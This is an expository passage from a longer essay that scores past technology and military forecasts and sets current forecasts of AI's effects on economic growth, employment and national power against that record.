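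Precise weapons also spread to other countries. In the war that began in 2022, both Russia and Ukraine have used cheap drones to watch the front and hit individual vehicles and soldiers. Each side can see much of what the other does near the front, roughly as Owens expected, but the war has been slow, with heavy losses, rather than a quick victory for the better-informed army.

### How Kott and Perconti scored military forecasts

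Kott and Perconti found in 2018 that 81 military forecasts from the 1990s had an average accuracy of 0.76, which suggests that the forecasters did well. The forecasts came from five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, an army study and a novel by an intelligence officer. Kott and Perconti left out vague statements and those about nuclear weapons, ships or purely air operations. They also removed qualifications, so "possible if research succeeds" became a flat prediction.

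Between four and ten experts rated each forecast, giving 637 ratings. A forecast scored 1 if a complete system anywhere in the developed world had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even as an experiment. Partly correct forecasts could score about 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. When experts disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing answer instead of averaging the ratings, giving extra weight to the experts who knew the field best and to clear published evidence. For the forecast that a tank or gun would operate without a crew, six experts gave 1, one gave 0.7 and one gave 0, so the prevailing answer was 1 rather than the average of 0.84.

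The total depends on what counts as success.

| Measure | Share of the 81 forecasts |
|---|---|
| Average score | 0.76 |
| Scored 0.5 or more | 81% |
| Scored above 0.5 | 73% |
| Research still active and making progress | 89% |

Forecasts about sensors scored highest, at 0.95, and forecasts about weapons fired at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. The latter score is low partly because forecasters contradicted one another, so they couldn't all be right. One forecast was that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, and another was that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons.

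Some of the other forecasts, such as "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield," were safe predictions in the late 1990s. Without a naive forecast for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 0.76 reflects foresight. Kott and Perconti thought that leaving out technologies nobody predicted was a more serious limitation than the experts' differing interpretations. They were senior managers of the US Army's research laboratory, which had an interest in showing that long-range forecasts are useful for planning research.

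The score also measures almost nothing about national power. A forecast that drones would exist counted as a success even if only America's enemies had them. Kott and Perconti deliberately excluded forecasts about how armies would fight and did not assess whether a weapon had helped anyone win, so a forecaster could have scored 1 on every item and still wrongly expected an easy victory in Iraq.

### What the forecasters misjudged

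| Forecast | The technology | The leading country | The response of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's Fifth Generation will dominate | Wrong design, decades too early | Wrong | Large, but did not decide the outcome |
| America will lose chips, then computers | Overrated memory chips | Wrong about Japan, right about factories moving abroad | Missed Korean competition and Intel's change of product |
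| The internet will weaken autocracies | Right that it would spread | Not part of the claim | Missed how well states would learn to censor |
| Information technology will make American forces dominant | Mostly right | Right in the 1990s | Missed insurgents and the spread of cheap precision weapons |

The two forecasts about Japan went wrong mainly because forecasters misjudged which products would matter. Those who made the forecasts about autocracies and war understood the technology better but underestimated opponents who had strong reasons to adapt. Chinese officials risked losing power if they failed to control the internet, and Iraqi insurgents risked being killed if they fought in the open. Forecasters could have anticipated some of this, since China was already blocking websites in the 1990s and guerrillas had fought better-equipped armies for centuries.

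Defenders of the warnings about Japan can argue that the forecasts failed because people acted on them. This is plausible for chips, where American companies and the government both changed course before the recovery, but not for the Fifth Generation, whose machines would have found few buyers even if DARPA had done nothing. The argument also lets a warning's supporters claim success whether or not the danger arrives. Testing it requires checking whether the response was early and large enough to change the result. In chips, Korean competition and the demand for personal computers probably mattered more than Sematech.

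## Present forecasts about AI, set against this record

Governments, banks and technology companies now forecast how artificial intelligence will affect growth, jobs and national power, as they once did for computers, but they disagree far more this time. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade, which range from 0.1 percent to 30 percent. In 1997, even *Wired*'s "long boom" required the world economy to grow by only about 6 percent a year.

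### Fourteen forecasts of growth

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts that banks, international organisations and academics published between March 2023 and September 2025. The table shows some of them.

| Forecaster | Extra growth per year, in percentage points | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, MIT | 0.07 | Share of tasks affected × cost savings |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 | Similar, with slow adoption |
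| International Monetary Fund, for Europe | 0.2 | Acemoglu's method with European data |
| McKinsey | 0.1–0.6 | Not given in the list |
| OECD | 0.25–0.6 | Task savings, adoption and links between industries |
| Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel | 0.68–1.3 | Acemoglu's formula, and comparison with older technologies |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | Share of work that AI could do |
| Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh | growth reaches 18% a year | Machines can do all work within 20 years |
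| Epoch AI | growth reaches 30% a year | Model of investment in computing and automation |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, because some refer to total factor productivity and others to labor productivity or GDP. The highest, from Epoch AI's model, is also not quite a prediction. The model's lead author, Ege Erdil, wrote that it produces such growth with some reasonable inputs, but Erdil expects that growth to take longer.

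The 14 forecasts are not fully independent of one another. The International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank both used Acemoglu's method. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assumed an extra 1.5 points a year, citing Goldman Sachs and one other study. Many reports in the late 1990s similarly repeated a single company's claim about internet traffic, though Goldman Sachs, unlike that company, published its reasoning.

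### Acemoglu's calculation

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate of AI's economic impact in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used a standard result called Hulten's theorem. If a technology cuts the cost of a task, total productivity rises by roughly the saving multiplied by that task's share of the economy. For example, a 10 percent saving on a task that makes up 5 percent of the economy raises total productivity by about 0.5 percent.

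The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of Aghion and Bunel, two French economists who used the same formula in the same year.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could help with | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating within ten years | 23% | 50% |
| Labor cost saved on each | 27% | 40% |
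| Labor's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| Gain in total factor productivity over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu's version works as follows:

1. Multiply the first two inputs to find how much of the economy AI affects: 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent.
2. Multiply the next two to find how much it saves on those tasks: 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4 percent.
3. Multiply the results: 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percent a year.

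An earlier version gave 0.71 percent, which the formula yields with a labor share of 57 percent. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to about 0.5 percent because the available studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

Aghion and Bunel's forecast is about ten times as large. About four-fifths of the gap, on a logarithmic scale, comes from their estimate that AI affects 30 percent of the economy rather than 4.6 percent. The size of the saving on each task matters much less. So the forecast depends mainly on a guess about how widely firms will use AI.

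Leontief and Duchin also multiplied adoption by labor saved, which gave a saving of 56 percent in typing. Acemoglu's figures, 23 percent for adoption and 27 percent for labor saved, give a saving of 6 percent in the tasks that AI could help with. The 27 percent is better evidence than the trade-magazine figure that Leontief and Duchin used, since it averages measured gains among workers who used AI. But the 23 percent comes from a 2024 study of computer vision, in which Maja Svanberg and colleagues estimated how much of the work of interpreting images would have been worth automating at the costs they estimated. Applying that figure to language models in 2034 is a guess, and the International Monetary Fund and the Penn Wharton Budget Model both reused the figure.

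Leontief and Duchin were nearly right about typists but wrong about office work as a whole. Acemoglu could also be right about every task studied so far but wrong about the total, in his case because his inputs describe the AI of about 2023. Oliner and Sichel's formula for computers had a similar weakness, since nobody could have used it in 1995 to foresee the investment boom.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tried to correct for this. In its experiments with consultants, analysts and managers, each year of progress in AI models cut the time to complete a task by another 8 percent. It extended that trend to estimate average productivity gains of 175 percent per task and about 20 percent for the whole economy over a decade. The 20 percent figure is probably too high, because the calculation seems to use a gain in speed where Acemoglu used a saving in cost. Someone who works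 175 percent faster takes 64 percent less time, and using that figure instead would lower the estimate for the economy to about 7 percent.

Other critics object to what the formula leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but excludes the most important ones, especially faster research. A formula based on making existing tasks cheaper does not account for a new drug or a new industry.

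Acemoglu has changed his view of the technology somewhat, but not his view of the economics. In an October 2026 interview, reported in a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), he acknowledged that AI agents had arrived sooner than expected but maintained that firms were slow to use them in production. In an essay of July 2026, translated in Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), he still expected that within ten years AI would be able to take over less than 5 percent of work entirely. The essay cites Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997 but brought consumers little benefit for two decades.

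### What economists and AI specialists expect

The most careful survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). It questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete it.

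Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical work. Economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. Respondents then forecast the economy, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming each one in turn. The table shows median forecasts of annual GDP growth, first overall and then assuming rapid progress.

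| | 2025–29 | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' growth forecast of 2.5 percent is above most official and private forecasts, which are near 2 percent. But the economy had grown 2.4 percent a year over the previous five years, so their forecast is almost the same as assuming that recent growth will continue. They expect total factor productivity to grow 1.2 percent a year, compared with a recent 1.0, which implies that by 2030 AI will have added about half as much as computers did in the late 1990s.

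Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption to explain why impressive AI would change growth so little, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey for general readers. They also cited an aging population, trade wars and shortages of power and chips.

The summary's term "leading economists" overstates the participants' prominence, since only two of the economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147, or 3 percent, completed the survey. Karger and colleagues weighted the economists' answers to correct for experience and region, which changed the results little, but weighting can't correct for people who declined because they thought the exercise pointless. The survey also closed in February 2026, before most of that year's progress in AI.

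The forecasters surveyed by Karger and colleagues disagreed mostly about what capable AI would do to the economy. Economists and AI experts gave nearly the same probability of moderate or rapid progress, 61 and 62 percent, but forecast quite different growth for the late 2040s even when told to assume rapid progress. According to Karger and colleagues, Cunningham has argued the opposite, that forecasters largely agree on the economics and differ over whether very capable AI will arrive.

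That result may not extend to people who expect the fastest progress. The AI Futures Project, the research group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, expects far faster progress than the average AI expert in the survey. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. An economist who gives rapid progress by 2030 a 14 percent chance disagrees with them about the technology as well.

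### The usual error, applied to 2.5 percent

The Congressional Budget Office's five-year forecasts of growth have had a typical error of 1.1 percentage points a year. If the surveyed economists are about as accurate, their forecast of 2.5 percent implies roughly a two-thirds chance that annual growth will be between 1.4 and 3.6 percent. Growth in that range would make the economy between 7 and 19 percent larger after five years.

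The economists forecast 3.3 percent growth if AI progresses rapidly, which is within this range. Growth of 3.3 percent would be weak evidence that AI caused a boom, because official forecasts have often missed by that much without AI.

The range is too narrow if the trend changes. The 1.1 points is an average over four decades, and the errors were much larger when productivity growth changed pace. The CBO's early 1996 forecast was too low by 2.0 points a year. Allowing for an error of that size in either direction would widen the range around 2.5 percent to between 0.5 and 4.5 percent.

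AI could also change the trend by more than computers did. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) works out what different assumptions about AI imply for the United States in 2030. The paper comes from the research institute of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The table combines its results with figures from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

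| Scenario for 2030 | Share of tasks AI is used for | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | 0.1 points higher |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | nearly a third | +32% | nearly 12% |

An extra 32 percent over six years means about 4.7 percentage points more growth a year, over four times the typical forecasting error. Past errors can't give the probability of this extreme scenario because they come from a period in which nothing like it happened. Treating them as a bell curve would make it look practically impossible. Korinek and colleagues don't give a probability either, and they say that the scenarios are not predictions. Readers therefore have a range of outcomes without probabilities, as they did in 1991 with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' low, moderate and high growth paths.

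The surveyed economists seem to allow for some of this. Pooling their individual probabilities gives an 80 percent range of 0.7 to 4.6 percent for growth in 2025–29, which is wider than the range of about 1.1 to 3.9 percent that the CBO's record alone would give.

### The 47 percent estimate and its successors

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, is the source of the most famous number about AI and jobs, an estimate that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, first judged whether each of 70 occupations could be fully automated. They then fitted a statistical model relating those judgments to government ratings of the dexterity, creativity and social skill each job requires, and used it to estimate the probability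 that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They counted anything above 70 percent as high risk.

"The Future of Employment" (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated what machines would be able to do, and explicitly did not predict how many jobs would disappear. Many readers took it as a forecast of job losses anyway, and as such it has done badly so far. American payrolls grew from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to about 159 million in 2025. The paper gave accounting and auditing jobs a 94 percent probability of being automatable, but their number grew from about 1.1 million to 1.4 million in the first ten years.

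In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn pointed out that the method overlooked differences between people with the same job title. Many workers in "high-risk" occupations spend much of their time on tasks that are hard to automate. The paper used workers' own descriptions of their tasks and estimated that 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk.

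Frey and Osborne's two-decade forecast runs until 2033, and AI may yet do most of an accountant's work. But their ranking already looks dated, because the model gave writers and software developers about a 4 percent chance of automation, and language models turned out to be good at both writing and programming. Roessner's experts made the opposite mistake in 1984, when they expected machines to understand speech about two decades earlier than it happened.

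Newer studies usually measure "exposure", the working time that AI could save. According to *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), the standard method rates each task by whether AI could halve the time it takes without loss of quality. The paper also cites critics who note that exposure measures what is technically feasible, and research that found large gaps between exposure and actual use. Karger and colleagues found no relationship between exposure scores and which occupations economists expected to grow or shrink by 2030.

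Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a forecast in May 2025 that will be easier to score. He said AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. Only the extreme scenario among Korinek and colleagues' three reaches that range. Because Amodei said "could", a lower rate would not strictly prove him wrong, and many forecasters in the 1990s hedged the same way. But if unemployment stays below 7 percent through mid-2030, that would count heavily against his warning.

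Korinek and colleagues' model at least avoids the error that produced Leontief and Duchin's boom in farm work. It compares the economy with and without AI, and in it output rises as costs fall and displaced office workers move into other occupations. In the extreme scenario, wages in office and professional work are 11.5 percent lower than without AI, while wages elsewhere are 34 percent higher. The model assumes that robotics does not advance rapidly before 2030. If it did, many of the jobs that absorb displaced workers would be at risk too.

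### Official projections and the data so far

The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats AI much as it treated word processors. Its staff consider one occupation at a time and assume employers will adopt the technology gradually. In *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025), they projected that from 2023 to 2033 the number of insurance claims adjusters would fall by 4.4 percent and of customer service representatives by 5.0 percent, while the number of software developers would grow by 17.9 percent.

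The Bureau's record gives reasons to doubt both its projected job losses and its projected job gains. It badly underestimated the loss of typists' jobs and overestimated the growth in programmers' jobs. But it also expected automation to eliminate many factory jobs that then grew in number, so simply scaling up its projected losses would be a mistake.

The Congressional Budget Office also assumes a small effect. Its early 2026 outlook allowed for generative AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Karger and colleagues report that the office expects total factor productivity to grow 0.8 percent a year from 2025 to 2029 and 1.1 percent a year in the late 2040s. It also expects about 62 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, almost the same as now. The surveyed economists expect 58 percent, or 55 percent if AI progresses rapidly, in which case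 they attribute roughly 10 million lost jobs to AI.

The surpluses projected in 2001 vanished, which showed the risk of relying on a single projection when Congress may act on it. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf (a former director of the CBO) and Sheiner (2026) instead examine federal debt under various combinations of faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income for owners of capital. This approach makes sense because the government taxes wages more heavily than profits, so AI could make the country richer and still bring in less tax revenue than expected.

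The data for 2026 are mostly inconclusive. As Luck noted, labor productivity rose quickly over the year to the first quarter, but total factor productivity barely grew. The share of adults in the labor force fell from 62.6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026, possibly because the population is aging.

Signs of an effect are stronger among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to other workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to employers' adoption of AI, so something else may have caused it. In September 2026 Korinek and colleagues still described the effects on the labor market as relatively muted. According to a *New York Times* article quoted by Wladawsky-Berger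 (2026), most economists see little evidence of disruption but are "starting to take seriously the possibility" that it will come soon.

### The case for comparing AI with computers

So far AI has followed the early history of office computers quite closely. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). At 180 percent, each release took about twice as much coding activity as before. Word processors had a similar effect, leading offices to produce more drafts and longer reports.

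Companies report the same gap between use and results. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 percent of respondents said that AI had any effect on their operating profit, a share no higher than the year before.

David's account of electric motors would explain both findings. Faster coding helps a company little until it also speeds up testing, design and sales, which requires people to change how they work together. Aghion and Bunel calculated that AI will add about 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it has the same effect as computers had in America in the late 1990s.

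Both findings are less discouraging than they first sound. A 30 percent rise in releases would be an enormous gain for most industries. A company whose gain from AI had grown from 1 percent of profits to 10 percent would have answered yes to McKinsey's question both times, so the answers would not show the increase. Solow's remark about computers was also accurate in 1987, and productivity growth accelerated just eight years later.

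### The case against

The most serious objection to judging AI forecasts by this record is that AI increasingly does research by itself, which earlier computers did not. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, a forecaster can't assume the fairly steady improvement that made chip prices predictable.

Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of whether AI is speeding up its own development. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). It said AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One new model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on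 November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

The October report is better evidence because it included measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave no number and had a new product line to promote. Both accounts could be true if gains from AI have replaced gains that once came from elsewhere, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Something like that happened with chips, where firms needed more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of improvement.

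The AI Futures Project relies on evidence about a different company, Anthropic. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, that means AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. METR said anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate would not be surprising, which gives a factor of 1.2 to 2.4 for AI's part. This is a rough estimate for one company over a short period. The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, which was correct for two years, also began as this kind of estimate.

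The group also revises its dates often. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one researcher's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), but admitted that their earlier method had "huge weaknesses". In November the group brought its dates for automated research much closer. Quick revision helps when conditions have really changed, and slow revision badly hurt the CBO's forecasts in the 1990s. But a forecaster who reacts strongly to each surprise will also predict some booms that don't happen.

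Even AI that is very good at research might not speed up the economy much at first. Suppose a research project has ten steps of equal length, and AI cuts the time for nine of them to almost nothing. The project still takes about a tenth as long as before, and speeding up those nine steps further makes almost no difference if the last step is a clinical trial or building a factory. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews the economics of such bottlenecks, including a recent model in which growth could still accelerate without limit if AI took over the remaining steps fast enough. In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI's help with research raises labor productivity by less than 1 percent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. They consider this a lower bound, because the model leaves out some of the ways better research leads to more automation.

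AI may also differ from computers in how much labor it can replace. Leontief's comparison of workers with horses failed because displaced typists could move to jobs that computers could not do. The comparison would hold if machines could do those jobs, and every other job, for less than a person needs to live on. In Korinek and Suh's scenario of full automation within 20 years, growth rises to about 18 percent a year and wages fall by about 85 percent. The forecasts from the 1980s and 1990s that came true can't be used to judge whether this will happen, because computers never came close to replacing all labor.

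The argument from slow adoption also assumes that people have to learn new ways of working, which in David's account is why factories and offices were slow to benefit from new technology. An AI that could redesign a company's procedures and carry them out would remove part of that delay, though not the part that comes from laws, contracts or customers who prefer to deal with a person. It makes sense to expect a delay like the computer's for AI that assists employees, but the history of the electric motor is a much weaker guide to AI that can replace whole departments.

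### Three dated claims about national power

Forecasters also expect AI to decide which countries lead the world, as Feigenbaum and McCorduck expected of Japan's Fifth Generation project. Most of these claims have no deadline, but three have deadlines that allow them to be scored within a few years.

China's government announced in July 2017 that the country would be the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan. The size of the industry is a poor test, because officials can decide what counts as "core", just as IDC once decided what counted as the "internet economy". A better test is whether, at the end of 2030, Chinese models lead in evaluations run outside China and foreign companies that are free to buy American models choose Chinese ones. If Chinese developers are still following American designs with a delay of a few months, the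 plan will have failed on its main goal even if sales reach the target. In late 2026 the strongest public models were American, and Chinese companies were some months behind, though they led among models that anyone can download and run.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei forecast that AI smarter than nearly all people at nearly everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would require millions of chips. If export controls kept those chips from China, he wrote, the United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead. The forecast succeeds if such AI exists by the end of 2027, the controls hold, and no Chinese developer matches it for several years. It fails if Chinese developers match it within months despite the controls, or if the AI arrives and the American lead brings no visible economic or military advantage. If Washington lets China buy the chips, the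 forecast of a lasting lead can't be tested. Amodei runs a company that competes with Chinese developers, and Feigenbaum had a similar commercial interest in 1984 as the co-founder of two AI firms.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would be running some form of project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, because officials would see such AI as decisive for national security. This prediction would be correct if a federal program is directing the training of the most advanced models by the end of 2028. Government contracts, safety tests and export restrictions should not count, since they already existed when Aschenbrenner wrote. Karger and colleagues asked economists about a program on that scale, which would spend $120 billion a year in federal money on AI research and infrastructure. Assuming rapid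 AI progress, the economists expected it to add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth by 2030, the same amount they expected from a program to retrain workers.
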